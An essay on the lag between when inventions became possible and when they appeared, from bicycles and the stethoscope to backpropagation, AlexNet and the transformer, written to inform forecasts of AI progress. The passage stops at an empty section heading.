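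Some of his multiples clearly took a long time. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his in the United States. Either some prerequisite was missing for much of that time, or the machine was possible and dozens of people failed to get it right.

Potter also uses the survey to question Clancy's worry about ideas whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect. His list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and the share of inventions with rivals is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he did not separate them from inventions that people knew they wanted. A list of historic inventions also cannot include ideas that everybody missed, which are the ones Clancy is worried about.

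### Asking an AI model for the date of ripeness

Potter's later study, from 2026, estimates when inventions first became possible, which a count of rivals doesn't show. He asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to judge two dates for each of 166 inventions: the earliest at which the invention was plausible and the earliest at which it was straightforward.

He found that 64 per cent of the inventions came within 50 years of the plausible date and 90 per cent within 50 years of the straightforward one. More than half came within about 10 years of the straightforward date. But 18 per cent had an average gap of over 100 years.

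Tabarrok concludes in Marginal Revolution that people tend to invent useful technologies quite quickly once they are possible, and calls this reassuring. He lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as inventions that came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning as nearly as late.

Forecasters have less reason for reassurance, because 36 per cent of the inventions (about 60) came more than 50 years after they were plausible. The choice of date also greatly changes the estimated average wait. If inventions arrive at a constant rate, the average wait is about 49 years when 64 per cent arrive within 50 years, and about 22 years when 90 per cent do.

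An idea seems to become ripe for a competent team sometime between Potter's two dates, when the invention became plausible and when it became straightforward. An invention may be plausible when only an exceptional person could manage it, and straightforward once ordinary engineers could. The straightforward date is also partly circular, since an invention becomes straightforward in part through other people solving most of the problems on the way to it. We should therefore expect most inventions to come soon after that date.

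Even on that measure, there are more late inventions than a constant rate would produce. If half of all inventions arrive within 10 years, half of the remainder should arrive in the next 10, and so on, leaving about 3 per cent still to come after 50 years. Potter's figure is 10 per cent. We would expect this if some ideas are much harder to find than others, as the counts of multiples also suggested. A forecast that uses only the typical lag would miss these late inventions.

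### Can a model judge what was possible?

Hindsight could bias Claude's ripeness dates in either direction. Histories usually describe the route that the successful inventor took. If Claude treats everything the inventor used as necessary, it will date ripeness too late and underestimate the lag. But an invention often seems simple to someone who already knows the answer, so Claude may also overlook a difficulty that held people up for decades, and date ripeness too early.

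Lilienfeld described a transistor in 1926, about twenty years before Bell Labs built one. Potter thinks Lilienfeld's device would almost certainly have been impossible to build with the materials of the time, so it would probably be wrong to count those twenty years as a delay after the transistor became possible.

Earlier models made many mistakes on a similar task. In 2024 someone asked Claude and Google's Gemini for discoveries that only one person or group had made, and had to delete many of the suggestions because others were known to have made the same discovery independently. The remaining list still included the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Two radio astronomers at Bell Labs found it by accident while a group at Princeton was preparing to look for it. Potter used a later version of Claude, which may know more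 history, but that knowledge doesn't settle counterfactual questions about what people could have done.

Historians can disagree about when an invention became possible even when they know the technology well. Crawford puts the earliest date for a practical computer at 1907, but adds in The Roots of Progress that it might have had to wait for more reliable vacuum tubes. ENIAC, completed in the United States in 1945, used more than 17,000 of them. However, he knows of no failed attempt to build a computer with worse tubes, and some engineers said reliability was less of a problem than people had feared. The lag before ENIAC could therefore be as long as 38 years, or much shorter.

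If Claude's dates are off by twenty years in either direction, Potter can still conclude that an invention with a lag of two centuries came very late. But Potter can't distinguish a lag of two years from one of twelve, which is the distinction an AI forecaster most needs.

Potter has published the full prompt and the answer for each invention, so others can check them. A useful test would be to have historians date a sample of the inventions without seeing the model's answers. Another would be to combine his two studies. If short gaps between rivals indicate short lags, inventions with several successful makers should have arrived sooner after they became possible than inventions with only one.

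### From the first thought to a useful machine

The American sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan had tried to measure delays in invention 90 years earlier. According to Ballandonne, he turned his doctoral dissertation into two 1935 books, *The Sociology of Invention* and a study of the ship, which he wrote after Ogburn told him he needed a case study. Benoît Godin's *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) gives the average intervals from *The Sociology of Invention*.

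| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| From the first thought of the invention to a working machine or patent | 176 years |
| From there to the first practical use | 24 years |
| From practical use to commercial success | 14 years |
| From commercial success to important use | 12 years |

The 176 years don't contradict Potter, because Gilfillan started counting when somebody first thought of the invention, which could be long before anyone had the means to make it. People imagined flying machines centuries before there was an engine light enough to power one. A few very long waits like this can also raise the average a lot. If nine inventions take 20 years each and the tenth takes 1,600, the average is 178.

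The later intervals are more useful, although they aren't lags in finding an idea either. They add up to 50 years between a working machine and important use. A study that stops at the first working version, as Potter's may do for many inventions, leaves out this period. It still matters for AI forecasts, because a new method that works on a small problem may need years of improvement before it makes a powerful system possible. But it is probably much shorter for software, since nobody has to build new factories or persuade people to replace old machines before using a better algorithm.

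### Why three simple inventions came late

Crawford proposes in The Roots of Progress that we can call an invention late only if it was technically possible and there was a market for it. Technical possibility can require scientific knowledge as well as parts and materials. He also warns that a quick look at how an invention works is not enough to show that it could have come much earlier.

The bicycle looks like a strong candidate for an invention that came long after it became possible. In 1817 the German inventor Karl Drais demonstrated a machine with two wheels in line, which the rider pushed along with his feet. Makers in Paris added pedals to the front wheel in the 1860s. The modern form, with a chain driving the rear wheel, arrived in 1885, and air-filled tyres followed three years later.

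Materials probably explain much of the wait for the modern bicycle, which needed precise chains, light wire wheels and good steel tubing. In 1817 these were all poor or expensive. Roads are a less convincing explanation for the whole delay. They made early machines unpleasant to ride, and the English called the pedal bicycles of the 1860s boneshakers, but people still bought them.

The forty-odd years between Drais's machine and pedals are the hardest part to explain. Cranks had been familiar for centuries, and a good workshop in 1817 could have made the wooden wheels and iron parts of the first pedal bicycles. One suggestion is that riders did not realise they could balance with both feet off the ground. If so, the missing prerequisite was a small discovery that anyone could have made by coasting down a hill.

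The wheeled suitcase is a simpler example. Bernard Sadow, who worked for an American luggage company, thought of his in 1970 while dragging two heavy suitcases through an airport. Other inventors had patented wheeled luggage and luggage carriers decades earlier, but had mostly lacked a market. Wealthier travellers had porters, and railway passengers seldom had to carry their own bags as far as passengers in a large airport did. Even in 1970, several department stores turned Sadow down before Macy's agreed to sell his suitcase. The version with a long rigid handle, which is much easier to pull, came only in 1987.

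A lack of demand can't explain the stethoscope's late arrival in the same way, because doctors had always wanted to know what was wrong inside the chest. René Laennec invented it in Paris in 1816, when he rolled up paper to listen to a young woman's heart without putting his ear to her chest. Anyone in antiquity could have made a hollow tube, and Greek doctors already put their ears to patients' chests.

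But a sound is useful for diagnosis only if the doctor knows what causes it. In 1761 the Austrian doctor Leopold Auenbrugger described how to detect fluid in the chest by tapping it, much as his father had tapped barrels to find how full they were. Few doctors took this up until Jean-Nicolas Corvisart, who taught Laennec, published a French translation of his account in 1808. By then doctors in Paris were routinely comparing patients' symptoms with what they found at autopsy, and Laennec made the same kind of comparison to work out which sounds went with which diseases. Much of the knowledge that made a listening tube valuable was therefore recent, even though tubes themselves were ancient.

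The table compares the lags we get by counting only the physical parts with those we get by including a later prerequisite.

| Invention | Physical parts available | Lag from that date | Possible later prerequisite | Lag from that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals on a two-wheeler, 1860s | Middle Ages | Several centuries | Drais's machine, 1817 | Over 40 years |
| Wheeled suitcase, 1970 | Late nineteenth century | About 80 years | Mass air travel by jet, about 1960 | About 10 years |
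| Stethoscope, 1816 | Antiquity | About 2,000 years | Auenbrugger's book, 1761, or its translation, 1808 | 55 or 8 years |

A hidden prerequisite therefore explains most of each delay, but that doesn't always help an AI forecaster. The wait for the suitcase is the least relevant, because AI companies already have a strong incentive to remove any obstacle they can identify. The stethoscope is more relevant, because if we had known only that doctors wanted better diagnoses and could make tubes, we would have predicted it many centuries too early. A forecast based on compute could also be too early if the missing prerequisite is knowing what to use the compute for.

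We should also be careful not to explain away every delay, because a historian who looks hard enough can always find something that changed shortly before an invention appeared. Drais's machine was plausibly necessary for the pedal bicycle, but people could have built it centuries earlier too, so calling it a prerequisite only moves part of the delay to an earlier invention.

### Discoveries that nobody else was close to making

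The 2024 collection of singletons, or discoveries with one maker, grew out of an online discussion about which scientists had made the most difference. The person who started the discussion argued that the first person to make a discovery changed little if someone else would soon have made it anyway. Researchers who want their own work to matter should therefore study singletons. There were already many lists of multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one person, but no lists of singletons.

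Singletons, or discoveries made only once, are hard to verify because rivals who were close may have stopped when they heard the news. Participants suggested evidence that would help, such as testimony from rivals that they were nowhere near the answer, or a lost result that experts immediately recognised as a major advance when it turned up decades later.

General relativity is a better candidate than special relativity for a discovery that might have waited a long time without Einstein, because it required more obscure mathematics and the people who came closest were following his work. Special relativity was suggested because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics but did not draw Einstein's conclusion about space and time. However, Einstein later wrote that the theory had been "ripe for discovery in 1905".

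#### Mendel

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed pea plants and counted how many descendants had each version of a trait. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the offspring had round seeds, but about a quarter of the next generation had wrinkled ones. He explained this by supposing that each plant carries two factors for a trait and passes one on at random. If R stands for round and r for wrinkled, two Rr plants produce RR, Rr, rR and rr in equal numbers, and only the rr plants have wrinkled seeds.

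Mendel published his theory of heredity in 1866, but it had little influence until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results within a few months. Historians dispute how independent the three were and how well each understood the theory. Even so, a list of simultaneous discoveries that began in 1900 would make the idea look as if it had just become ripe.

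In fact it had been ripe for at least 34 years, and probably much longer. Mendel's experiment needed a garden, patience, careful counting and simple arithmetic. Gardeners had crossed plants long before him, though few if any had counted the results over several generations as he did.

People who call Mendel a singleton point out that nobody repeated his work for 34 years. Others reply that he made little difference, because biologists noticed his work only when they were about to find the same laws without him. Both can be right. His case is good evidence that people can overlook an available idea for decades, but it also shows that finding an idea isn't enough to make others take it up. By 1900 biologists had observed chromosomes and had become much more interested in how traits pass between generations, so they had more reason to care about his ratios.

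For a forecast, the 34 years before other researchers took up Mendel's paper matter as much as any wait before he published it. An AI idea that nobody uses will not produce a more capable system, even if it was published as soon as it became possible.

#### Shannon

Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, is a more recent case and in some ways a closer parallel to AI. Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, which had obvious reasons to want to know how much information a line could carry. His best-known formula gives the answer for a line with random noise:

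C = W log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the range of frequencies the line can carry, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. A line with a range of 3,000 cycles per second and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second.

Those who consider Shannon's theory a singleton argue that the closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley at the same company in the 1920s, was about twenty years old and lacked his central ideas. They say nobody else got much closer in the meantime. Shannon's thoroughness may have saved further time, since he did alone what often takes a group of scientists years.

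However, several others derived expressions similar to Shannon's formula at about the same time, including Norbert Wiener and William Tuller at MIT, André Clavier in New Jersey and Jacques Laplume in France. Only Shannon proved that, with suitable coding, people can send messages at any rate below C with as few errors as they like. Engineers had generally assumed that they could reduce errors only by sending more slowly or using more power.

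Whether Shannon's work counts as a multiple therefore depends on which part we mean, as with Edison's light bulb. Several people discovered the formula within a year or so, but apparently only Shannon discovered the theorem that made it important. From the dates of the formulas alone, we might conclude that the whole theory would have arrived in 1948 without him.

The length of the delay before Shannon's information theory is also uncertain. If Hartley's 1928 measure of information was the last important prerequisite, the theory took about twenty years to arrive. The war may have delayed it by drawing engineers into other work, or brought it forward by making them study noisy signals and secret codes. A lack of money or interest doesn't seem to explain the whole delay, because Bell Labs had plenty of both. Its engineers could keep improving their existing ways of making lines carry more without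 asking whether there was a general limit.

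## Neural networks before 2012, when ideas waited for hardware and data

The main ideas behind modern neural networks have fairly clear dates, and so do the machines and datasets that made them useful, so we can check which came first. A neural network has layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Training means adjusting the weights until the network gives good answers. Researchers knew the basics of building and training these networks by 1989, but the networks did not beat other methods at recognising ordinary photographs until about 2012.

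### How backpropagation works

To train a network, we need to know how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Backpropagation finds all these effects in one pass, working backwards from the output with the chain rule of calculus. If we instead changed one weight at a time and reran the network, a network with a million weights would need about a million runs for a single adjustment.

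Suppose we multiply an input of 2 by a weight of 3, so a middle neuron gives 6. We then multiply that value by a second weight of 0.5 to get an output of 3. The right answer is 2, and we measure the error as half the square of the difference.

1. The output is 1 too high, so a tiny rise in the output raises the error by 1 times that amount.
2. The second weight multiplies 6, so its effect on the error is 1 × 6 = 6.
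3. The middle neuron's value is multiplied by 0.5, so its effect is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
4. The first weight multiplies the input of 2, so its effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

If we lower each weight by a hundredth of its effect, the output falls from 3 to about 2.63. Reusing the middle neuron's result in the last step saves computation. In a large network, thousands of weights share such results. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes a 1982 observation that calculating a function together with all its derivatives usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as calculating the function alone, however many variables it has.

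Backpropagation needs neurons whose output changes gradually. If a neuron can only output 0 or 1, a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing, so the calculation doesn't show how to adjust the weight.

### One calculation with many discoverers

| Discoverer | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970, in English 1976 | Estimating how rounding errors build up in a long calculation |
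| Paul Werbos | About 1971, thesis 1974 | Modelling intelligence, then fitting a model to political data |
| David Parker | 1985 | Training neural networks |
| Yann LeCun | 1985 | Training neural networks |
| David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | 1982, published 1986 | Training neural networks |

All of them used essentially the same calculation, but Linnainmaa was not trying to make a machine learn. He did not promote his method as a cheap way to find derivatives either, and Griewank says it attracted little notice until he phoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. Griewank also credits a chemical engineering group that used the method about five years before Linnainmaa, and he rediscovered it himself in 1987. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has written at length about credit in AI, dates the first efficient application to neural networks to a 1981 paper by Werbos in *Who invented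 backpropagation?*

Hinton said in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* that the versions of backpropagation before Rumelhart's were "mainly independent inventions". Synced (2020) reports that he claims only to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, meaning that the middle layers come to detect useful features nobody specified. That demonstration made the method popular. So the arrival date is 1970 if we mean the calculation and 1986 if we mean a convincing way to train networks.

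A list of simultaneous discoveries drawn only from neural network papers would show three teams making this one within about a year of each other, but it would miss the earlier discovery, as with Mendel's laws.

### Why neural-network researchers missed it

The first neural-network researchers badly wanted something like backpropagation. According to the online history *backstory of backpropagation*, most of the parts existed by 1962, but different researchers had them. Control theorists had used closely related mathematics since the 1950s. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford were training a single layer by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning machine called the perceptron, had discussed neurons with continuous outputs and had tried to send error signals back through the layers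 using makeshift rules.

Widrow and Hoff spent years trying to train two-layer networks and gave up. Widrow later said they "would have given our eye teeth" for backpropagation. Their artificial neurons output only 0 or 1, as nearly everyone then believed real neurons did. Werbos took his backpropagation method to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, who told him that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and declined to get involved.

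Werbos's thesis committee first doubted that his method would work and later called it too trivial for a doctorate. He got his degree by using it to forecast political change. When he gave the thesis to an expert on pattern recognition in 1975, it disappeared under other papers on the man's desk. A 1978 journal article mentioned the method but, for lack of space, left out the appendix that explained it.

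Even the people who made backpropagation famous hesitated. When Rumelhart described it to Hinton in 1982, Hinton argued that it would get stuck at solutions only locally best. He spent more than a year on a rival method. When he then asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation, all ten students refused, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

Computers in the 1960s were fast enough for a small demonstration of backpropagation. Minsky said in 1991 that the method typically took 100,000 repetitions, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it, which is a fair point about large problems. But Rumelhart saw that the crucial test was a small problem called XOR, in which the network must answer 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network needs a middle layer to solve it, and two neurons in that layer are enough. One training step takes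 perhaps 100 arithmetic operations, so 100,000 steps take ten million. The IBM 7094, a large computer introduced in 1962, could do roughly 100,000 operations a second and would have finished in about two minutes.

The lag for backpropagation on small networks was therefore about twenty years, from 1962 to somewhere between 1981 and 1986. Demand was high at the start, but few people were still looking after the early failures. The first explanation the history suggests is bad luck, and the second is the mistaken view of neurons.

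### Convolutional networks and AlexNet

In a convolutional network, the same small set of weights scans every part of an image, so a feature learned in one corner can be recognised in another. Kunihiko Fukushima published an early version, the neocognitron, in 1980, but did not train it with backpropagation. LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, banks were using LeCun's technology by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than 10 per cent of the cheques deposited in the United States.

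But it did poorly on larger and more complicated images, and most researchers moved on. Then in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Entrants had five guesses to name the object in each picture. AlexNet's final entry was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

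AlexNet's design was close to LeCun's, but it had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as the 60,000 in a network he described in 1998. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) say in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new introduction, that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

The computation came from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. In 2006, Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for other work. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet in five or six days on two gaming cards that had gone on sale in late 2010. An ordinary processor would have taken hundreds of times longer.

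The data came from Fei-Fei Li, who began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 and published it in 2009, with 14 million images. She had calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to label the images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, cut the time to two years.

AlexNet appeared about two years after the graphics cards and images it used were both available, if we date that to late 2010. That is a short lag, and other groups were close. Dan Cireşan and colleagues were already training deep networks on GPUs, and Krizhevsky and colleagues describe part of AlexNet's design as similar to Cireşan's.

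But the date of ripeness depended on Li as well as on technology. Few people in computer vision thought a huge dataset would help, and a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far". Without her, the dataset might have arrived years later. A forecaster who assumes that data simply accumulates would miss her influence.

### The wrong kind of compute

The history of GPUs also makes it harder to say what counts as "enough compute". Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Ordinary processors work through instructions more or less in sequence and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. They run varied programs well but are poor at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks require.

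Several groups built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but Hooker says most were designed for logic programs, then the main approach to AI. Without a mass market, chips specialised for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving. Demand for video games eventually funded suitable hardware, GPUs, unintentionally. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

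Compute-based forecasts usually count operations but ignore what kind of program can use them. Today's AI chips are built around matrix multiplication, so some new ideas are easy to test on them and others are slow. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Such an idea might need its own hardware before anyone can tell whether it is good, and she estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

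Her argument is hard to test, as she admits, because nobody can rerun history with different machines. Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, partly to create a market for those chips. AI companies now have enough money to do this, unlike the neural-network researchers of 1990.

### Old algorithms and new datasets

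Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, thought the wait was mostly for data. In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), he measured how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six famous AI advances.

| Advance | Age of the algorithm (years) | Age of the dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
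| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet nears human performance at classifying objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's system matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | Under 3 |

He suggested that the algorithms behind breakthroughs are often published before the right data is available. If so, the need for missing ideas would add little time to a forecast.

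The table is good evidence that some ideas wait a long time for the means to use them. It can't show that ideas usually come before the means, because Wissner-Gross started from breakthroughs. His list could not include an advance that didn't happen because nobody had the idea, or a large dataset that sat unused for twenty years for the same reason.

His dates also depend on which ingredient he counts. Each system used a "variant" of the old algorithm, and the variant may contain the newer ideas that made it work. GoogLeNet, for example, used dropout, a training technique that Hinton's group introduced in 2012. If dropout was essential, the newest idea was only two years old when GoogLeNet appeared, and was more recent than the dataset.

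Researchers sometimes made or gathered the datasets for the project or for similar research. Google collected the text for its translation system in the same year as the breakthrough, so the short interval between dataset and breakthrough is weak evidence of what had been holding translation back. Wissner-Gross also left out compute. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, which probably mattered more than its library of grandmaster games. We would expect to see old algorithms and recent datasets even if compute was the constraint.

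He guessed that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams within a few years, given the right data. Language models later passed many exams, but they used a new design, the transformer, and much more compute than anyone had used in 2016.

### Small ideas that came late

Hinton attributes the failure of backpropagation in the 1980s to mistaken ideas as well as a lack of resources. His lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, give four reasons: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong function in each neuron. Fixing the last two problems required no new equipment.

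Starting weights matter because their effect on a signal compounds from layer to layer. If each neuron has 100 inputs and the random weights have a typical size of 0.01, the signal shrinks to about a tenth at each layer, and to about 1/100,000 of its original size after five layers. With a typical size of 0.1, it stays about the same. Scaling the starting weights to the number of inputs became widely used in deep networks after 2010, although LeCun's team had already done this in 1989.

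The usual function for a neuron was an S-shaped curve. The logistic curve, for example, has a slope of at most 1/4, so ten layers of it can shrink the error signal to less than a millionth of its size as it travels back, unless large weights compensate. The rectified linear unit, max(0, x), gives zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged, so its slope is 1 for any positive input. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer network reached a given training error six times faster with it than with an S-shaped function. Vinod Nair and Hinton introduced it to many deep-learning researchers in 2010, but it is very simple, and Werbos had already used a piecewise linear function in the paper he wrote for his thesis committee.

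Dropout switches off each neuron with a probability of one half for each training example. No neuron can then rely on particular others, so the network is less likely to memorise its training data. Dropout takes a few lines of code and roughly doubles the training time.

Researchers overlooked such fixes partly because they had misdiagnosed the problem. In the abstract of a talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton proposed to overcome the lack of labels and the difficulty of training by first teaching the network to model unlabelled data. This improved speech recognition in 2009, but AlexNet worked without it, and according to the later slides, training doesn't require it. A forecaster who asked the leading experts in 2008 which idea was missing might well have got the wrong answer.

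### LeCun's 1989 network with later ideas

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader and measured how much later ideas improved it. Students can now repeat the experiment with Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023). The original network had about 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he made similar ones from a later collection.

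| Version | Test error | Mistakes in 2,007 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods, original amount of data | 4.09% | 82 |
| 1989 methods, about seven times more data | 2.74% | 54 |
| Later ideas, original amount of data | 1.59% | 32 |
| Later ideas and more data | 1.25% | 24 |

The later ideas removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes, while the extra data alone removed a third. A new error measure and a better way of adjusting the weights reduced the error rate to 3.59 per cent. Shifting the training images by a pixel, which gave the network more varied examples, reduced it to 2.19 per cent. Dropout and rectified linear units, with longer training, produced the remaining reduction.

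Using more compute for extra passes through the data did not help much with the original methods. The later ideas needed only about four times as much training, or twelve days on the 1989 workstation. But Karpathy kept the network the same size, so his experiment doesn't measure what compute contributed through larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon run out of improvements without a bigger computer.

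The result is strong evidence that people could have had useful ideas much earlier, at least for reading digits. But it makes those ideas look easier to find than they were, because Karpathy already knew which ones worked. A researcher in 1989 would also have had to try many bad ideas, and one workstation could test only about thirty a year, at twelve days each. Karpathy's laptop could run thirty tests of that size in about three hours. Faster computers therefore speed up the search for ideas even when each idea could have run on older machines, which supports Barnett's suggestion that algorithmic progress depends on hardware.

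Rectified linear units were also less obviously late than dropout. Karpathy found that swapping them in alone made little difference on this small network. They are probably a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that their advantage grows with compute, so a researcher who tried them in 1989 might reasonably have dropped them.

### Which ideas were late

All three orders of arrival appear in this history, sometimes for the same idea.

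| Idea and use | Means available | Idea shown to work | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation on small networks | About 1962 | 1981–1986 | Idea about 20 years after the means |
| Dropout on small images | About 1989 | 2012 | Idea up to 23 years after the means |
| Rectified linear units in large networks | About 2010 | 2010–2012 | Idea soon after the means |
| Convolutional networks with backpropagation, for photographs | Late 2010 | 1989, on digits | Idea about 20 years before the means |

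A forecaster in 1962 who knew when computers and datasets would be good enough to recognise photographs would have said 2010, about two years too early. Backpropagation's twenty-year lag did not add to the delay, because the hardware took even longer. A delay in inventing dropout could have mattered much more. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that their network overfitted substantially without it, so if nobody had thought of dropout or a substitute by 2012, AlexNet might have had to wait, even though the graphics cards and photographs were already available.

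## The transformer and the compute its rivals and successors needed

AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards. After that, a shortage of compute no longer explained well why ideas that a medium-sized network could test had not appeared. The most important idea since then is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which eight researchers working at Google published in June 2017. They reported how much computation it took to train and which earlier results they had used, so we can estimate its lag more closely than that of most inventions.

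### Attention

By 2014 several groups were translating text with a pair of neural networks. These were usually recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. One network (the encoder) read an English sentence, and another (the decoder) wrote the French translation using only the encoder's final state. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this state was a bottleneck, because it had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Cho and other colleagues had already found that translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer.

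Their solution, attention, was to keep the encoder's state at every word and let the decoder look back at all of them. Before writing French word i, the decoder receives a weighted average

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j,

where h_j is the state at English word j and α_ij is the weight on that word. A small network gives each English word a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The weights change gradually with the scores, so backpropagation can train the whole system, and nobody has to tell it which words correspond.

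Bahdanau and colleagues measured the results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for similarity to human translations. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the network scored 26.75 with attention and 17.82 without it. Longer training raised the score with attention to 28.45. Moses, a conventional translation program, still scored higher, at 33.30, although the network did slightly better than Moses on sentences that contained only words in the network's vocabulary.

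Attention came within about a year of the 2013 and 2014 papers whose weakness it corrected. But Bahdanau and colleagues also cite a 1997 paper that proposed translating with neural networks, so someone might have found that weakness much earlier if more people had pursued the approach.

### How the transformer works

A recurrent network has to process words one at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity idle. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence and relied on self-attention, which relates each word in a sentence to the others.

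The network calculates three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. If the matrices Q, K and V hold these lists for all the words, and each key has d_k numbers, then

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

1. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ compares each word's query with every word's key and gives a score for each pair.
2. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists.
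3. Softmax turns each word's scores into weights.
4. Multiplying by V gives each word a weighted average of the values.

The base model does this eight times in parallel at each attention layer, with different weights each time, so a word can draw on several kinds of relationship. It also adds a signal for each word's position, because the formula ignores word order.

For a sentence of n words, each represented by a list of d numbers, self-attention takes roughly n²d operations per layer, while a recurrent layer takes nd². With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, that is about 1.3 million operations compared with 13 million. The recurrent layer also takes 50 steps one after another, while self-attention takes a small, fixed number of steps regardless of sentence length. For long texts, however, self-attention takes more operations than recurrence, about ten times as many at 5,000 words.

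Vaswani and colleagues trained the base transformer in 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 cards. It scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best earlier published system, an ensemble of convolutional networks, had scored 26.36 and taken 23 times as much computation to train.

### The same model on the graphics cards of 2012

Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training the base model took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. A gaming card of the kind that trained AlexNet could do about 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP a second at most. If it ran at 30 per cent of that speed, one card would have needed

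3.3 × 10^18 / (0.3 × 1.5 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 million seconds,

or 85 days. Eight cards would have needed 11 days.

These figures are probably too high. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of cards and by 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP a second, which is close to the P100's top speed, so their total includes capacity that the P100s probably didn't use. If the older cards had worked as efficiently as the P100s, one card would have taken about 25 days, and eight would have taken about three.

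A team has to train a new design many times to get it right. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculated that all the training runs in the transformer paper used a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight of the older cards could have done this in 39 to 130 days. The total leaves out experiments that Vaswani and colleagues didn't publish. If those took ten times as much compute as the published ones, eight cards would have needed one to four years, and a team in 2012 would have wanted more cards.

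Memory would have been tight. AlexNet's cards had 3 gigabytes each, and the base model's 65 million weights, plus the extra numbers its training method stores for each one, take up about 1 gigabyte. The remaining space would hold only a few sentences at a time. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) reports that larger batches of sentences gave better translations and faster training, but a program can get much the same effect by adding up the results from several small batches before it adjusts the weights.

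Compute therefore allowed a convincing test of the transformer by about 2012, five years before anyone published one.

### What else the transformer needed

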